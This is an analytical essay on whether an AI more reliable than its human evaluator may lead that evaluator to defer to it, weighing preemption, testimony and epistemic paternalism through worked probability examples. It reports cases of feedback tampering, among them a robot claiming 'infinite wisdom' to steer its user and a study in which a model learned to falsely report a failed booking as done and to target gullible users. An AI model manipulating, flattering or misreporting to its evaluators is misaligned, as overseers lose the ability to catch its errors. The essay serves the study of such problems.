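# When a reliable AI may lead its evaluator to defer to it

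## An evaluator who is less reliable than the AI

Developers often train AI systems to produce more of what people judge to be good. The *evaluator* is the person or group whose judgment serves as the system's reward, or decides whether anyone accepts its output. This works well enough while the evaluator knows better than the system. But once the system is right more often than the evaluator, it can gain more approval by getting the evaluator to trust it, and the evaluator who trusts it will also be right more often. This section asks whether an AI may bring about that trust and, if so, how.

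Suppose an evaluator has to judge whether claims are true or false, and half of them are true. Working alone, the evaluator gets 70% of them right, while the AI gets 90% right. Their errors are independent given the truth, so among the true claims, and likewise among the false ones, the evaluator is equally likely to make a mistake whether the AI is right or wrong. A source's *reliability* is the share of questions in a stated domain that it answers correctly, here 70% for the evaluator and 90% for the AI. The domain has to be stated because an AI that is right 90% of the time about chemistry may do much worse on contract law.

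### How approval becomes reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. Evaluators pick the better of two answers from the model, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those picks. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment Tampering*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points to two weaknesses in this method. The model writes the answers that evaluators compare, so it influences its own training data, and the comparisons record which answer evaluators picked but not why they picked it.

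A cruder scheme is enough for true and false claims. The AI gives an answer and earns one point of reward if the evaluator approves it. An evaluator who judges alone approves an answer when it matches their own. The two answers match when both are right (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), so the evaluator approves 66% of the AI's answers. That figure can rise in two ways.

| | AI's reliability | Evaluator's accuracy | Answers approved |
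|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator judges alone | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| AI becomes perfect, evaluator judges alone | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| AI stays as it is, evaluator adopts its answers | 90% | 90% | 100% |

If the AI stopped making errors, its approval would rise by four points, because an evaluator who is wrong 30% of the time would still reject 30% of correct answers. If the evaluator trusted the AI completely, approval would rise by 34 points with no change to the answers. Partial trust raises approval proportionally, by 3.4 points for every tenth of the claims on which the evaluator defers to the AI, and raises the evaluator's accuracy by 2 points. Training that rewards approval therefore favours building trust far more than improving answers, at least where the answers are already good.

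*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) calls this kind of problem *feedback tampering*, in which the AI changes the evaluator, or the evaluator's feedback, so that it gets more reward without doing better work. The paper draws the training process as a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the AI's actions to its reward. Some paths go through the state of the world, as when the AI does the task and is rewarded for it. Others go through the feedback from which the AI learns what counts as a good state, and feedback tampering uses these. The AI has an incentive to influence anything on either kind of path, where "incentive" means only that the influence would help raise the reward, not that the AI wants or plans to exert it.

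The main example is a small grid in which an agent carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user may want rocks, diamonds, both or neither. The agent can find out by visiting an expert, who reports the user's wishes correctly, or a fool, who approves of anything. The agent's reward model treats either one's feedback as correct. After visiting the expert, the agent collects only what the user wants, which on average is half of the items. After visiting the fool, it collects everything and counts all of it as reward, so it usually counts more reward than it would after visiting the expert, but on average the unwanted items cancel out the wanted ones and the user gains nothing.

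Another of their examples concerns trust more directly. A robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user, "given my infinite wisdom", that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a comfortable afterlife. The user then asks for rocks. Nothing in the robot's record supports the wisdom it claims, and the user has no way to check.

Training a model on approval can teach it to deceive or manipulate its evaluators without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had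 gone through. In another, the model played a therapist, and only a few users, whose background stories described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to target those users, even when they were only 2% of the total, and to behave normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated and the feedback was designed to be exploitable, the experiment is weak evidence of how often real training goes wrong. It does show that ordinary optimisation can lead a model to exploit its evaluators when doing so is rewarded.

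### Why influence alone cannot be the fault

A rule that an AI must leave its evaluator's judgment alone would also forbid some honest explanations. Suppose the evaluator would have marked a true claim false. The AI answers "true" and sets out a proof. The evaluator follows the proof step by step, sees the mistake in their own reasoning, and approves. The AI would have given the same answer without the proof, but its reward has gone from zero to one because the proof changed the evaluator's judgment. On the causal diagram, the honest proof affects the reward through the same path as the robot's infinite wisdom.

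An answer with a proof is often better than one without, so one could reply that the proof is part of the work. But we would then have to explain why a proof improves the work and a compliment to the evaluator doesn't, which is the original question.

An AI also could not avoid influencing its evaluator by keeping quiet, because even a verdict with no explanation influences an evaluator who knows that the AI is usually right. In *REALab*, which describes a test environment for tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) assume that an AI can influence any feedback mechanism. They acknowledge that tampering is tricky to define precisely, even where the intuitions are clear.

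Everitt and Hutter's wording leaves open whether the running case is tampering. They describe manipulation of the user as eliciting feedback "that boosts agent reward but not user utility". The evaluator who adopts the AI's answers goes from 70 correct judgments in a hundred to 90, which looks like a gain in utility, so on that reading there is no tampering. But they object to influence over feedback because the user, not the agent, should decide what is good, and if the evaluator simply repeats the AI's verdicts, the AI decides. The visit to the fool is an easy example because it neither raises the user's utility nor leaves the decision to the user. When a trusting evaluator defers to a reliable AI, only the second problem arises.

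### Two tests for legitimate influence

People who try to separate good influence from bad tend to use one of two tests. The *accuracy test* allows an influence if it makes the evaluator right more often. The *informed-judgment test* allows it if it moves the evaluator towards the judgment they would make if they were informed.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes a version of the accuracy test. It draws on the study of animal signals, where a signal can count as reliable if the receiver is on average better off heeding it than ignoring it. By this standard, an evaluator who is 70% accurate is better off heeding an AI that is 90% accurate. But the paper counts a white lie as deception even when it benefits the hearer, so benefit alone does not settle whether a signal is deceptive.

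Kumar and colleagues come close to the informed-judgment test. In their example of a personal assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation, and feedback is corrupt to the extent that it differs from this. Some of the difference comes from biases in the user's information. It seems to follow that an evaluator who rejects a correct answer out of ignorance is giving corrupt feedback before the AI has done anything, and that a good explanation would correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, but adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish this from manipulation in practice.

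On the accuracy test, letting the evaluator adopt the AI's answers seems to do better than explaining them. Suppose the AI answers a thousand claims, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and explains every answer, including the wrong ones, which it believes are right. An evaluator who adopts every answer gets 900 right. An evaluator who weighs the explanations may catch some of the AI's errors, but will also reject some correct answers because they didn't follow the explanations. Say the explanations are excellent, and the evaluator now accepts 95% of the correct answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. The evaluator then gets 855 plus 40, or 895, right, which is much better than 70% but still below the 900 from adopting every answer. If the explanations are so persuasive that the evaluator accepts every answer, the result is 900 again, no better than if the evaluator hadn't read them.

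Explanation works better than deference only if the evaluator rejects more wrong answers than correct ones from the AI. Because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, the evaluator must reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct ones. This is possible in mathematics, for instance, where a careful reader can check a proof they could never have found. But it is difficult for an evaluator who starts at 70% accuracy, and it gets harder as the AI improves.

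The informed-judgment test gives a less definite answer, because the answer depends on whether the evaluator must be informed of the facts that bear on the claim or of the AI's record. Some writers doubt that any such test can work. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews the attempts its author could think of to define manipulation and related notions, and concludes that none helps much with the technical problem of building an AI that talks to people without manipulating their desires. That may be true of definitions for engineers to build into an AI, but the two tests can still be used to classify cases, and they give different results for some of them.

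### Three ways to gain an evaluator's agreement

An AI whose only goal is approval could get it in several ways, and the phrase "raising trust" is too vague to describe them all.

The AI can *give reasons for the claim*, such as a proof, a measurement, or a document that the evaluator can open. The evaluator then learns something about the question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as persuasion that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

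The AI can *give evidence of its reliability*, for example by showing that it was right about 180 of 200 earlier claims whose answers are now known. The evaluator learns only about the source from this record, not about the claim at hand.

The AI can instead *raise trust by means unrelated to its reliability*, such as fluent prose, flattery, or an air of confidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, distinguishes reasons that a person can consciously evaluate from cues that work on the emotions or that a person barely notices. One useful check is whether the same act would have raised trust just as much if the AI had been guessing. Flattery would have, but an AI that was guessing would not have had a genuine record of 180 out of 200 to show.

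An AI's expressions of confidence can fall on either side of that line. Imagine that the AI marks three-quarters of its answers "sure" and is right on 95% of those and 75% of the rest, which makes 90% overall. The evaluator then has good reason to trust the answers marked "sure" more than the others. If the AI sounded equally sure of everything, its tone wouldn't help the evaluator tell which answers were more likely to be right. Encouraging the evaluator's self-doubt can also fall on either side. Kenton and colleagues give, as one example of manipulation, making a person doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the AI's advice. But the evaluator in the running case is wrong on three claims in ten, so they have good reason to doubt their judgment. Telling them "you are probably wrong about this one" is fair when a record supports it, but manipulative when nothing does.

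The accuracy test alone does not distinguish these acts. An evaluator whom the AI has flattered into adopting its answers is right 90% of the time, and so is one who studied its record. The difference appears only when we consider a less reliable AI. If the AI had been right half the time, its flattery would have lowered the evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 50%.

In real conversations the routes mix. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied dialogues in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. When asked what had been persuasive, participants whose beliefs had weakened overwhelmingly named facts, evidence and logic fitted to their case, and far fewer named the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. This is some evidence that AI persuades by reasons, but people do not always know what persuaded them, and the study also found that trust in AI made some difference to the size of the effect. Even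 listeners who are persuaded by facts are taking the AI's word for any they don't look up.

### Testimony and deference

Philosophers call it *testimony* when a source tells someone that something is so, as a ground for believing it. Most people know their date of birth only by testimony. David Hume thought we are entitled to believe what people tell us because experience has shown that such reports tend to match the facts. Others have held that we may believe a speaker unless we have some reason not to.

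To *defer* to a source is to adopt its answer because the source gave it, without judging the question oneself. This goes further than taking testimony into account. One way to recognise deference is to imagine that the AI withdraws its answer. An evaluator who deferred would then have no reason left to believe the answer, while one who had followed a proof of it would still have the proof.

Deference can be sensible, as when patients defer to radiologists. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) finds good reasons to think that some AI systems could be *epistemic authorities*, sources substantially better placed than oneself to get at the truth in some domain. The reasons are stronger if authority rests on position and reliability and does not require the source to have beliefs or to mean what it says. The AI in the running case could plausibly be one. But the evaluator's approval is the AI's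 reward, whereas a patient's trust does not usually determine how the radiologist is trained.

The three main positions disagree about that double role. The first holds that the AI may lead the evaluator to defer if it really is more reliable. Some defenders of this position would have the AI's verdict replace the evaluator's own reasons altogether, a view known as preemption. The second holds that trust must rest on evidence the evaluator can assess, so the AI may show its record but may not use charm to win trust that its record would not support. The third holds that someone who oversees an AI must judge independently of it, however reliable it is, because an overseer who copies the AI's judgment cannot catch its mistakes.

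## The accuracy case for inducing deference

The case for letting a reliable AI induce deference has two steps: first, an evaluator who knows of a more reliable source does best to defer to it, and second, the AI is permitted to cause that deference. Philosophers worked out the first step with doctors, scientists and churches in mind, and most of their reasoning applies to AI. The second step needs a separate argument, and the closest thing to one comes from the law of evidence.

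### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave the argument for the first step in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An investor is deciding whether to sell some shares, and all he knows about a financial adviser is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. He could make up his own mind first and then give her view enough weight that she sometimes changes it. Raz argued that this compromise does worse than following her every time. The investor makes mistakes at her rate when he ends up agreeing with her but at his own higher rate when he overrules her, so he can match her record only by letting her judgment replace his.

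In the running case, the evaluator (70% reliable) and the AI (90%) disagree on 34 claims in a hundred. The AI is right on 27 of these and the evaluator on 7, so in a disagreement the AI is right about 79% of the time. An evaluator who always sides with the AI gets 90 claims right, while one who sides with it in a random half of the disagreements gets 80. If the evaluator must answer "true" or "false" and knows nothing else about the claim, their own view never changes which answer is best.

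Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from decisions to beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarizes the account she gave in a book two years earlier. According to her preemption thesis, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question. I still have those other reasons and may use them on other questions, but they no longer count towards my belief on this one. According to her justification thesis, I may treat someone's belief this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

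The authority need not be a person. Zagzebski thinks a GPS can be authoritative for a driver, because an authority is better placed than I am before it tells me anything. She adds that authority between people is stronger because it has an interpersonal side that navigation systems lack. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she also allows an object or even a strategy to stand in for one's own attempt to get the truth.

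Not everyone who accepts preemption accepts this argument for it. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, supports the thesis by looking at how we criticise each other. If I tell someone to take the scientists' word for something, I can't also blame them for failing to weigh all the evidence themselves. He thinks trust in general works like this. Parents who fill the house with cameras do not trust the babysitter, because trusting her would mean seeing a reason not to take that precaution. (An evaluator's judgment is itself a precaution against the AI's errors.)

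Keren objects that the investor in the track-record argument must either sell or keep the shares, while a believer can also suspend judgment. Suppose the evaluator believes the AI when the two agree and suspends judgment when they disagree. They then hold 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, and have no view on the other 34 claims. Full deference would give them 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones, which is 27 more true beliefs and 7 more false ones. Suspending judgment is therefore better only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true belief is good.

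Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that people will do better if they follow the authority in this. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than about believing truth could reasonably suspend judgment more often. But an evaluator who has to approve or reject every answer is in the investor's position, so Keren's objection affects what the evaluator should believe and not which answers they should approve.

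Keren's second objection is more fundamental. Suppose Al knows nothing about a subject, and Sue, a second-year student, is very likely to be wrong about it but slightly less likely than he is. Al improves his odds by believing Sue, but he still has no good reason to think that what she tells him is true. If someone asked how he knew it, he couldn't justify his belief by saying that his other methods were even worse. Keren concludes that believing on authority requires some justification for thinking that the authority has good reasons for its beliefs. An AI that is right 90% of the time is much more reliable than Sue, but the example shows that outperforming the evaluator isn't enough to justify believing the AI. If the evaluator were right 52% of the time and the AI 55%, deference would raise accuracy but still leave the evaluator with little reason to believe any particular answer.

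### Whether an AI can be an authority

Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and many philosophers doubt that current AI systems have intentions or beliefs. Rico Hauswald has proposed an analysis of epistemic authority that lets AI systems count as authorities alongside people. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald starts from deference and points out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. Bell would instead keep the existing concepts and reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, wherever the two are similar enough for the question at hand.

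Other philosophers disagree about how much an AI's accuracy establishes. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) opposes both the idea that high predictive accuracy gives an AI genuine expertise and the suggestion that people would be obliged to rely on its predictions. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori think that an AI can be a source of authority and trust whether or not it is an expert, and that it may be both an expert and a scientific instrument.

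Raz's argument uses only the two error rates, so it doesn't require settling any of this. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange applies preemption to any AI that a user recognises as an authority in some domain, and calls the view *AI Preemptionism*. He thinks the view has even more appeal for AI than for human experts, because an AI does not get tired, its outputs can be easier to reproduce, and it can improve much faster than a person, who needs years to build up expertise.

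Lange also counts AI's freedom from the social and economic pressures that can give human experts a conflict of interest as a point in its favour. The AI in the running case lacks that advantage, because its training rewards it for the evaluator's approval. Lange rejects AI Preemptionism, partly because a strong record can make an AI look infallible, but his own proposal still has users defer by default unless conditions he lists are met. His proposal and Preemptionism would produce the same verdicts on most claims.

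### What the evaluator's own view still adds

A true-or-false verdict leaves out how sure the evaluator is. Philosophers describe this with *credences*, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. On the usual definition, I defer to an expert about a claim X if

P(X | the expert's credence in X is p) = p.

If all I learn is that the expert is 80% confident of rain, I become 80% confident of rain. *Deference Done Right* includes objective chances and one's own future credences among the things one might defer to, so the expert does not have to be a person.

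The formula fails when the expert is modest. Suppose a forecaster's credences are exactly the ones that the evidence supports, but she is only 80% sure that they are. I then learn that her credences are the expert ones. If I copied all of them, I would have to be 80% confident of something that I have just learned for certain. A popular repair of the formula is too loose, because it lets me defer to someone I regard as an anti-expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues, 2021) proposes that I count as deferring to someone if I would prefer to make any decision using their opinions instead of my own. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to always expecting their estimates to be more accurate than mine.

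By this standard, the evaluator should defer to the AI before looking at a claim. Suppose the AI gives each of its answers a credence of 0.9, which matches its record. The evaluator's verdicts carry exactly as much information as the AI's answers would if someone flipped a quarter of them at random, so the evaluator's verdicts alone would not be the better guide for any decision.

Things change once the evaluator has looked at the claim and formed a view.

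| | Share of claims | AI's credence in its answer | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator agrees | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| Evaluator disagrees | 34% | 90% | 79% |

The AI is right 90% of the time overall, but the evaluator's view can be used to tell the claims on which it is more reliable from those on which it is less so. Suppose someone offers the evaluator a bet that wins £15 if the AI is right about a disputed claim and loses £85 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the bet gains £5 on average, but at the true probability of 79%, it loses about £5.60. An evaluator who had replaced their own credence with the AI's would mistakenly take the bet.

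One can measure the difference with squared error, the square of the gap between a credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). An evaluator who judges alone and is 70% confident in each verdict has an average squared error of 0.21. Adopting the AI's credences reduces this to 0.090, and combining both judgments in the best way reduces it to 0.084. Deference therefore achieves about 95% of the possible improvement. The remaining 5% counts against preemption as a thesis about how confident to be, since the evaluator can only get it by using reasons that preemption requires them to set aside. It doesn't count against preemption as a rule for approving answers, because the AI is still 79% likely to be right when the two disagree, which is well above one half.

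The last 5% also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator reaches the AI's answer on a random three-quarters of the claims and the opposite answer on the rest. This evaluator is also right 70% of the time. But now the AI is right 90% of the time whether or not the evaluator agrees with it, so the evaluator's view adds no information, and preemption gives the right credences as well as the right verdicts. If this evaluator combined the two judgments as though their errors were independent, their squared error would be 0.095, which is worse than if they had deferred.

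Defenders of preemption have something like the noisy copy in mind when they warn against counting evidence twice. If an expert has already considered everything I know, and I add my own reasons to her verdict, I give those reasons too much weight. An AI trained on people's writing and judgments will probably share some of its evaluator's mistakes, so real cases probably fall between full independence and the noisy copy. Most evaluators would find it hard to say where their own case falls.

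The evaluator may also have evidence that the AI lacks, such as a letter it was never shown. The evaluator should then want the credence that the AI would have if it took the letter into account. Usually the best way to find this out is to show the AI the letter and defer to its revised answer. The evaluator is then no longer copying the AI's original answer, but is still hardly using their own ability to weigh evidence. An evaluator who can't show the AI the letter needs to be good at judging how the letter fits with the AI's other evidence, and someone who could do that well would have less need to defer.

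So far we have assumed the evaluator is certain that the AI is the better source. Suppose instead that they are only 95% sure, and that they would otherwise stick with their own view. The AI gives a claim a credence of 0.9, and the evaluator, left alone, would give it 0.3. A natural compromise is to weight each credence by how likely it is to be the right one to use, which gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. This isn't preemption in Zagzebski's sense, because the evaluator's own reasons still count. Since nobody should be completely certain that a source is better than they are, people who hold that an authority's verdict is strong evidence to be weighed with one's own can claim to be right in principle. But 0.87 is so close to 0.9 that the difference would rarely change a decision, so the preemptionists' advice remains a good approximation for an evaluator who is nearly sure the AI is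 better.

### Questions on which the evaluator is the better judge

Average reliability can hide large differences within a domain. Suppose the evaluator is a nurse, a fifth of the claims are about nursing, and the nurse gets 95% of those right, while the AI gets 90% right on every topic. If the nurse can tell which claims are about nursing, relies on their own judgment for those, and defers on the rest, they get 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 91%, right, which is one percentage point better than always deferring.

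Lackey, a critic of preemption, similarly suggested following the expert except when you are certain that she is wrong. Preemptionists can reply that someone who can reliably spot an expert's mistakes on some questions is the better judge of those questions, so the expert was never an authority on them. That seems right, and the track-record argument still applies to the other four-fifths. But it also means that an AI's average score does not justify an evaluator's deference across a whole domain. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a version of preemption that similarly allows rational disagreement with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases.

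The exception helps only evaluators who know their own strengths. If the nurse is wrong about being more accurate on a fifth of the claims and is 70% accurate there too, judging those claims without the AI lowers overall accuracy to 86%. Making the exception gains one percentage point if evaluators are right about their expertise and loses four if they are wrong, so they should be more than 80% sure of it first. This favours deference as a default, at least for people who tend to overrate themselves.

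### From rational deference to induced deference

Suppose the evaluator would do best to adopt the AI's answers but is too sure of their own judgment to do so. If the AI got them to defer, by whatever means, they would make a third as many mistakes. They already want to judge correctly, so the AI would not be imposing a foreign goal on them. Raz justified authority in much this way. In the passage that Keren quotes, he says that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will comply better with reasons they already have by following the first's directives. On this view, the AI would be helping the evaluator do what they have most reason to do anyway, and if it held back, the evaluator would make twenty more mistakes in every hundred judgments.

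The accuracy case for inducing deference goes further than Zagzebski's argument supports. Her justification thesis depends on the evaluator's own conscientious judgment that the AI is more likely to be right. An evaluator who defers because the AI flattered them hasn't made that judgment, even if it would have been correct. Her account of when an evaluator should defer doesn't show that anyone else may produce deference by bypassing the evaluator's judgment.

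The missing premise is that people may sometimes interfere with how others reach their beliefs in order to make those beliefs more accurate. Alvin Goldman defended this idea in "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991), with the rules of evidence in American courts as a main example. A judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if the danger that it will mislead or unfairly prejudice them substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prosecutors generally can't bring up a defendant's past crimes just to suggest that he is the sort of person who would commit this one. An ideal reasoner would give those crimes the modest weight they deserve, but real jurors may give them far too much, and so may reach the truth more often without hearing about them. Goldman accepted that people should use all the evidence they have, but he denied that others must therefore give them all the evidence available.

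By the same reasoning, a paternalist who cared only about accuracy would sometimes have the AI withhold its explanations. As the earlier example showed, an evaluator can be slightly more accurate by adopting the AI's answers than by weighing even excellent explanations.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) extends the idea beyond the courtroom. He argues that people overrate their own judgment, and so can't be relied on to adopt the aids and restrictions that would correct it. A clinician may know that a statistical model predicts better than doctors do and still think they are an exception. He would therefore allow others to interfere with someone's inquiry without consulting them, under two conditions. The evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will leave some people epistemically better off and nobody worse off, and the epistemic reasons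 for it must align with any non-epistemic reasons that apply. Inducing deference in the running case seems to meet the first condition, since it would make the evaluator more accurate. The second condition is harder to meet if the evaluator's job is also to catch the AI's mistakes.

### When the source gains from the trust

In Goldman's courtroom example, the judge who keeps a defendant's record from the jury has no stake in the verdict. We would feel differently if the defendant decided which evidence was too prejudicial for the jurors to see, even if he were innocent and his decisions made them more likely to acquit him. An AI that leads its evaluator to defer to it is in the defendant's position, because every extra approval adds to its reward.

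A defender of the accuracy case can reply that the evaluator becomes more accurate whether or not the AI gains from being trusted. A doctor earns money when patients trust her, and they may still be right to trust her. This reply holds for an AI that really is right 90% of the time, but an AI is rewarded for building trust whether or not it is that reliable. The table shows what happens if an evaluator who is 70% reliable moves from judging alone to adopting every answer from each of three AI systems that differ only in reliability.

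| AI's reliability | Answers approved before | Answers approved after | Change in evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 100% | up 20 points |
| 70% | 58% | 100% | no change |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | down 20 points |

The accuracy case permits an AI to induce deference only if it is more reliable than the evaluator. But training on approval rewards all three systems for inducing deference, and it rewards them more the less reliable they are. Judges also make mistakes about what will mislead a jury, but their position doesn't reward them more for excluding evidence when they know less about the case.

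Another difference is that a jury that has heard only admissible evidence still has to weigh it and reach a verdict, while an evaluator who defers leaves the judgment to the AI. Ahlstrom-Vij's clinicians are a closer match, since a hospital that required them to follow a statistical model would also be replacing their judgment. But the hospital would impose that rule without the model persuading anyone, and it could first compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients.

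Developers could play the hospital's role. Suppose a developer tests the AI on claims whose answers it has established independently, finds that the AI is right 90% of the time, and instructs evaluators to adopt its answers on claims of that kind. The developer may have commercial reasons to overrate the AI, but before anyone defers, it can at least check whether the AI is reliable enough for the accuracy case to hold. The evaluators would gain the same twenty points, and the AI would not need to do anything to win their trust.

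## The case that trust must answer to evidence

The developer in the last example tested the AI before telling evaluators to adopt its answers, so the evaluators' trust rested on evidence that the AI was reliable. People who hold the second position, the *evidence view*, think all induced deference should rest on similar evidence. They think an AI may raise an evaluator's trust only through things that indicate its reliability, and only in a form the evaluator can assess. This means an AI may not win trust through flattery, even if it deserves that trust.

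The view assumes that a hearer needs evidence before trusting a speaker, which philosophers of testimony have long disputed.

### Whether a hearer needs reasons to believe

*Reductionists* hold that we may believe a speaker only if we have positive reasons to, and that these reasons ultimately come from perception, memory and inference. Hume, who appealed to experience, is the usual example, though Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern reductionist, holds that hearers need grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular topic, and should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or incompetent. She doesn't require them to show that testimony as a whole is reliable.

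*Anti-reductionists* hold that we are entitled to believe a speaker by default. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), argued that Hume's project can't succeed because nobody has enough personal experience to support it. For example, someone who checks a report about Peru against an atlas is checking testimony against more testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* also includes the argument that young children learn a great deal from their parents long before they could assess whether their parents are reliable.

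The dispute affects whether an evaluator should trust a new AI from the start. A reductionist would not accept its answers before seeing some of its record, while an anti-reductionist could accept them from the first day and stop if something went wrong.

### Whether the entitlement covers AI

Anti-reductionists had people in mind, and it isn't clear that their reasons apply to anything else. Coady's best-known argument is that we couldn't understand a community's reports unless most of them were true, because we learn what words mean by matching reports to the facts. This may be right about a community, but a language model uses words whose meanings people have already fixed, so we could understand its reports even if most of them were false. For example, a developer could train a model to answer every question wrongly in fluent English.

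The natural human tendency to tell the truth that Reid describes might partly carry over to language models, because they learn from text that people wrote, much of it sincerely. But someone who trusts a model for that reason is relying on a fact about its training, which is the kind of positive reason that reductionists ask for. In the running case, the AI also learns from approval, which gives it a tendency to say whatever the evaluator will accept. Bell notes that language models' tendency to flatter and agree with users bears on whether we are justified in relying on them.

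According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, anti-reductionists also argue that the vast knowledge we get from testimony depends on our belonging to an epistemic community. People who mislead others usually suffer for it, by losing friends, customers or sometimes a lawsuit. This gives hearers some protection even if they know nothing about the speaker. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) describes a similar assumption about research. Philosophers largely accept that scientists who can't check each other's work need to trust each other, not merely rely on each other. They also think such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, which seems to exclude AI.

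One reply is that the accountable people may be the ones who tested the system. Biologists rely on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, although nobody can follow everything it has learned. Their reliance is sensible because researchers with reputations to lose have compared its predictions with measured structures. The biologists trust the researchers and rely on the program. This seems a good answer to the worry about accountability, but anyone who gives it accepts the reductionists' point about AI, because the biologists wouldn't have been entitled to believe the program's predictions before anyone had tested it.

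The dispute may not matter much in the running case. Anti-reductionists agree that hearers lose their default entitlement to believe what they are told when they have a reason for doubt. An evaluator who understands the AI's training has such a reason, because the training rewards the AI for being trusted whether or not it is reliable. Similarly, a customer who learns that a shop assistant works on commission should want more than the assistant's word, but shouldn't assume that the assistant is lying.

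### Giving assurance

Richard Moran's "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) distinguishes telling someone something from giving them evidence of it. If you see my wet umbrella, you have evidence that it is raining, whether or not I wanted you to see it. On Moran's account, if I tell you that it is raining, I give you my assurance, which is a different reason to believe me. I take responsibility for the truth of what I said, and you can complain to me if it is false. Moran thinks that a hearer who treats my words only as evidence has ignored the assurance I offered.

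Jennifer Lackey has objected that assurance isn't worth much from a speaker who is usually wrong. This seems right, so the evaluator needs some idea of the AI's reliability even if assurance matters too. An AI also has trouble giving assurance. It can print "I guarantee it", but the AI in the running case loses nothing if an approved answer turns out to be wrong.

A company could give an assurance on the AI's behalf. Suppose it charges £2 for each answer and pays the customer £10 for each wrong one. On a thousand answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, it takes in £2,000 and pays out £1,000. If the AI were right only half the time, the company would pay out £5,000 and lose £3,000. A company that knew its AI was this unreliable would not offer these terms for long, at least if customers usually find out which answers were wrong. Such a guarantee is both an assurance in Moran's sense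 and evidence of reliability that a customer can assess without knowing anything about the AI.

### Expert or instrument

We usually decide whether to trust experts by asking about their training and reasons, and whether to trust instruments by calibrating them. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI is more like an expert or an instrument. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that shared opacity shows that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. She criticises a common argument by analogy, which treats both as "black boxes" because laypeople can't see inside an expert's reasoning and nobody can see inside many AI systems.

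Majszak and Sartori think that an AI can be both an expert and an instrument. They reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI could be a source of authority and trust, and that Boisseau's objections to this fail. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly finds that instruments that learn blur the boundary between instruments and agents, because they make inferences that scientists used to make themselves. But she doesn't credit these instruments with agency in any strong sense.

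On the evidence view, what we call the AI matters less than how it differs from both an instrument and a person. A thermometer's readings don't depend on whether anyone believes them, so a technician who has calibrated it can use it in similar conditions. The AI in the running case is more like a salesman, because training has rewarded it for being believed. But the evaluator can't judge it as they would judge a salesman, because the usual signs of dishonesty or incompetence in people may be missing. A sensible evaluator would therefore want the AI calibrated like an instrument, by someone who keeps that training in mind.

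### Objections to preemption

If trust must depend on evidence, the evaluator needs to be able to withdraw it. Several critics of preemption think that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict makes trust too hard to withdraw.

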